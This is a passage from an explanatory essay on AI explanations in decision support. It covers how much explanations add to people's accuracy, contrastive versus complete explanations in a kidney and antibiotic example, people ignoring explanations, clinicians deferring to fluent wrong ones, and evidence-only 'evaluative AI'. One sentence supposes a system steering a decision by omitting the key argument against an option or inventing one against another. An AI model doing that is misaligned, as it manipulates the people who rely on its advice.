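2. The most that it could add to what people already use: R(case) − R(their unaided choice).
3. What the explanation adds in practice: people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, measured in an experiment.

Suppose treatment P is right for 60% of patients, so a doctor who knows nothing else can be right 60% of the time by always choosing P. Perfect use of the patient's record would raise this to 90%, and knowing only what doctors choose unaided would raise it to 80%. An explanation can then add at most 10 percentage points. If the unaided choice and the explanation together would give 83%, the explanation itself supplies 3 of those points. The other 7 can be gained only if the explanation prompts the doctor to notice something in the record.

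A program usually computes an explanation from the case and the recommendation, so a perfect reasoner who has both would learn nothing from it. Explanations are useful only because people are not perfect reasoners. An explanation can save them work or draw their attention to something they would have missed.

A reanalysis of two earlier experiments applied these measures. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the other, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. In the second experiment, some people saw the words that supported the AI's recommended answer, and others saw the words that supported each possible answer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

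| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Important words highlighted | +10 (7 to 13) |
| | Two similar reviews, one with each label | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Random words highlighted | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Reasons for the top answer | +1 (0 to 2) |
| | Reasons for both answers | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Beer reviews | Reasons for the top answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |
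| | Reasons for both answers | −2 (−3 to −1) |

Explaining both answers did not help people judge the book reviews and made them slightly worse at judging the beer reviews. The second measure suggests this was because most of the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own choices already reflected. People are good at telling whether a review is positive, which the researchers could have found out before the experiment by asking a few people to judge the reviews without help.

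People are poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, so that task left much more room for improvement. But highlighting random words helped nearly as much as highlighting the important ones, and the two confidence intervals overlap. People can't learn from random words why the AI chose its answer, so some of the benefit must have another source. Perhaps the highlighting made people read more carefully. An increase in correct decisions therefore doesn't by itself show that people understood the adviser's reasons.

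This is weak evidence against contrastive explanations, because giving reasons for both answers side by side doesn't meet Lipton's difference condition. Each task also had only two possible answers, and the figures average over right and wrong advice. An explanation that helped people reject ten wrong answers but also led them to reject ten right ones would show no net effect.

### What a contrast leaves out

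In the maze study by Narayanan and colleagues, complete decision trees did as well as contrastive ones or better, although contrastive explanations are supposed to be easier to use because they are shorter. A shorter explanation can leave the reader more to work out. Half of the questions with contrastive trees led to "same as Alice", and the reader then had to recall Alice's rule and apply it to the position on the map.

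The main problem was more likely the time taken by the additional steps than forgetting, since 98% of participants passed a check on Alice's rule halfway through. Average accuracy ranged from 83% to 90% with complete trees and from 72% to 92% with contrastive ones, but with only about 50 participants, these differences may be due to chance.

The same problem can arise with advice. "P is safer than Q for this patient's kidneys" is short, but a doctor can check it only if she remembers what Q does to the kidneys. "Q requires normal kidneys, and this patient's kidney function is reduced" is slightly longer, but it saves her from having to remember this.

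Leaving out what the options share can also hide an error. Suppose the patient's record wrongly lists a viral infection as bacterial. The adviser recommends P, and the doctor asks why it didn't recommend Q. The correct contrastive answer is that the patient's kidney function is reduced. It doesn't mention the infection, because a bacterial infection is a reason for both treatments. But the infection is viral, so the patient needs neither drug. The unilateral explanation, "the infection is bacterial and the patient's kidney function is reduced", would have given the doctor a chance to object.

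A contrastive explanation should therefore be best at exposing mistakes about how two options differ, such as an out-of-date kidney reading, and worst at exposing mistakes about what they have in common. If the doctor had asked "why P rather than no antibiotic?", the answer would have been the infection. The right foil can reveal the error, but she has no reason to pick it unless she already suspects a mistake.

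One partial remedy is to show the shared assumptions separately, for example in a line above the explanation that reads "both treatments assume a bacterial infection". This makes the explanation longer and loses some of the advantage of contrast. None of these experiments tested it. To test it properly, researchers would need to plant both kinds of mistake and count how often people noticed each.

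### Whether people read the explanation

An explanation can't help people notice a mistake if they don't read it, and Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that people often don't. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. In most groups, the suggestion came with an explanation of which facts had influenced it.

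In one of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction telling some participants to pick the wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, and those who decided quickly did no worse than those who took longer, so they weren't simply careless. But they ended up only about as accurate as the AI, which was right 73% of the time.

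Spillner and colleagues found that people mostly looked at the explanation when they disagreed with the AI. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they spent 46% less time on their final answer, and they hardly ever abandoned an answer that the AI shared (0.68% of cases). They therefore did very little to check for mistakes that they and the AI both made, which are the hardest to catch. The hidden instruction appeared only in a case where everyone had already agreed with the AI, which partly explains why so many missed it.

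This is a particular problem for contrastive explanations, because someone who expected the recommended option has no foil, or alternative in mind, and is unlikely to ask "why not Q?" An adviser could raise the strongest alternative unprompted, but the person may well skip that too.

### Doctors, patients and laypeople

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions from images. An AI gave its own diagnosis and explained it in plain language. Laypeople tended to accept fluent explanations even when the explanations were wrong. This tendency was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. Even physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its diagnosis before forming their own.

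DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians' accuracy in the same study improved by 17.7% with the explanations and by 25.8% with the AI's diagnosis alone. The difference was not significant, so it doesn't show that the explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

Which explanations people prefer is a separate question. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were.

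This finding is about which explanations people like, so it isn't evidence that counterfactuals help patients judge a diagnosis. It may still matter in practice, because a hospital that uses one style of explanation for everybody will probably please one group more than the other, and people may not bother to read explanations they find unsatisfying. But wrong explanations mislead laypeople the most, so their satisfaction is a poor reason to choose a format.

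### Evidence without a recommendation

If people accept recommendations too readily, one solution is to stop giving them. Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". The system helps a person think of options and shows the evidence for and against each, and the person decides. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the general idea as a change in the direction of reasoning. People given a recommendation start from its conclusion and work backwards to see whether it holds, whereas people without one reason forwards from the evidence to their own conclusion.

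For the antibiotic decision, the doctor might see this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| P | Bacterial infection; safe with reduced kidney function | None in the record |
| Q | Bacterial infection | Reduced kidney function |
| No antibiotic | None in the record | Bacterial infection |

She can compare any two rows of the table, so the system doesn't have to guess her foil and can't make P look good by choosing a weak one. The table also shows the reason the two drugs share, so if she doubts that the infection is bacterial, she can see that both depend on it. But a full table can be long, and with seven exercises and seven criteria it would have 49 entries.

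The proposal also loses the benefit of the recommendation. In the exercise study, accepting every recommendation would have more than doubled the accuracy of people working without AI. Lists of evidence would probably have helped them, but they would still have had to weigh muscle against flexibility themselves. Removing the recommendation makes most sense when the person's judgement is about as good as the adviser's, or when the adviser lacks important information, such as what the patient wants.

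It also does not end over-reliance, because a person can rely too much on the evidence. A system can steer a decision without recommending anything if it leaves out the main argument against P or invents an argument against Q.

Tests so far have given mixed results. Reicherts and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ma and colleagues, who compared three designs on a simple text-classification task. The AI either recommended an answer, listed the features for and against every possible answer, or argued against the person's preferred answer. Each design had advantages and drawbacks, and recommending an answer was not always the most effective.

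Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues tested pilots on a more realistic task. One version of their system continuously collected relevant information and pointed out constraints at nearby airports, without recommending one. Pilots accepted this version more readily than recommendations, and it led to less over-reliance. Pilots who got both continuous support and recommendations decided faster. This study has the most encouraging result for error detection, but the system mainly saved pilots the work of gathering information from several sources. It didn't set out a case for and against each airport, so the result supports removing the recommendation more than it supports Miller's proposed replacement.

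Reicherts and colleagues tried another approach with 21 people, who had to adjust an investment portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor by choosing from 31 funds. One assistant recommended funds. The other asked people to write down what they planned to do and why. It then looked for gaps in the plan and inserted comments into their text, instead of recommending funds.

The assistant that commented on people's own reasoning fitted better with how they thought and led to slightly better portfolios. The one that made recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. People were evenly split on which they preferred. Portfolios have no single right answer, so the study can't show whether either assistant made people better at noticing bad advice.
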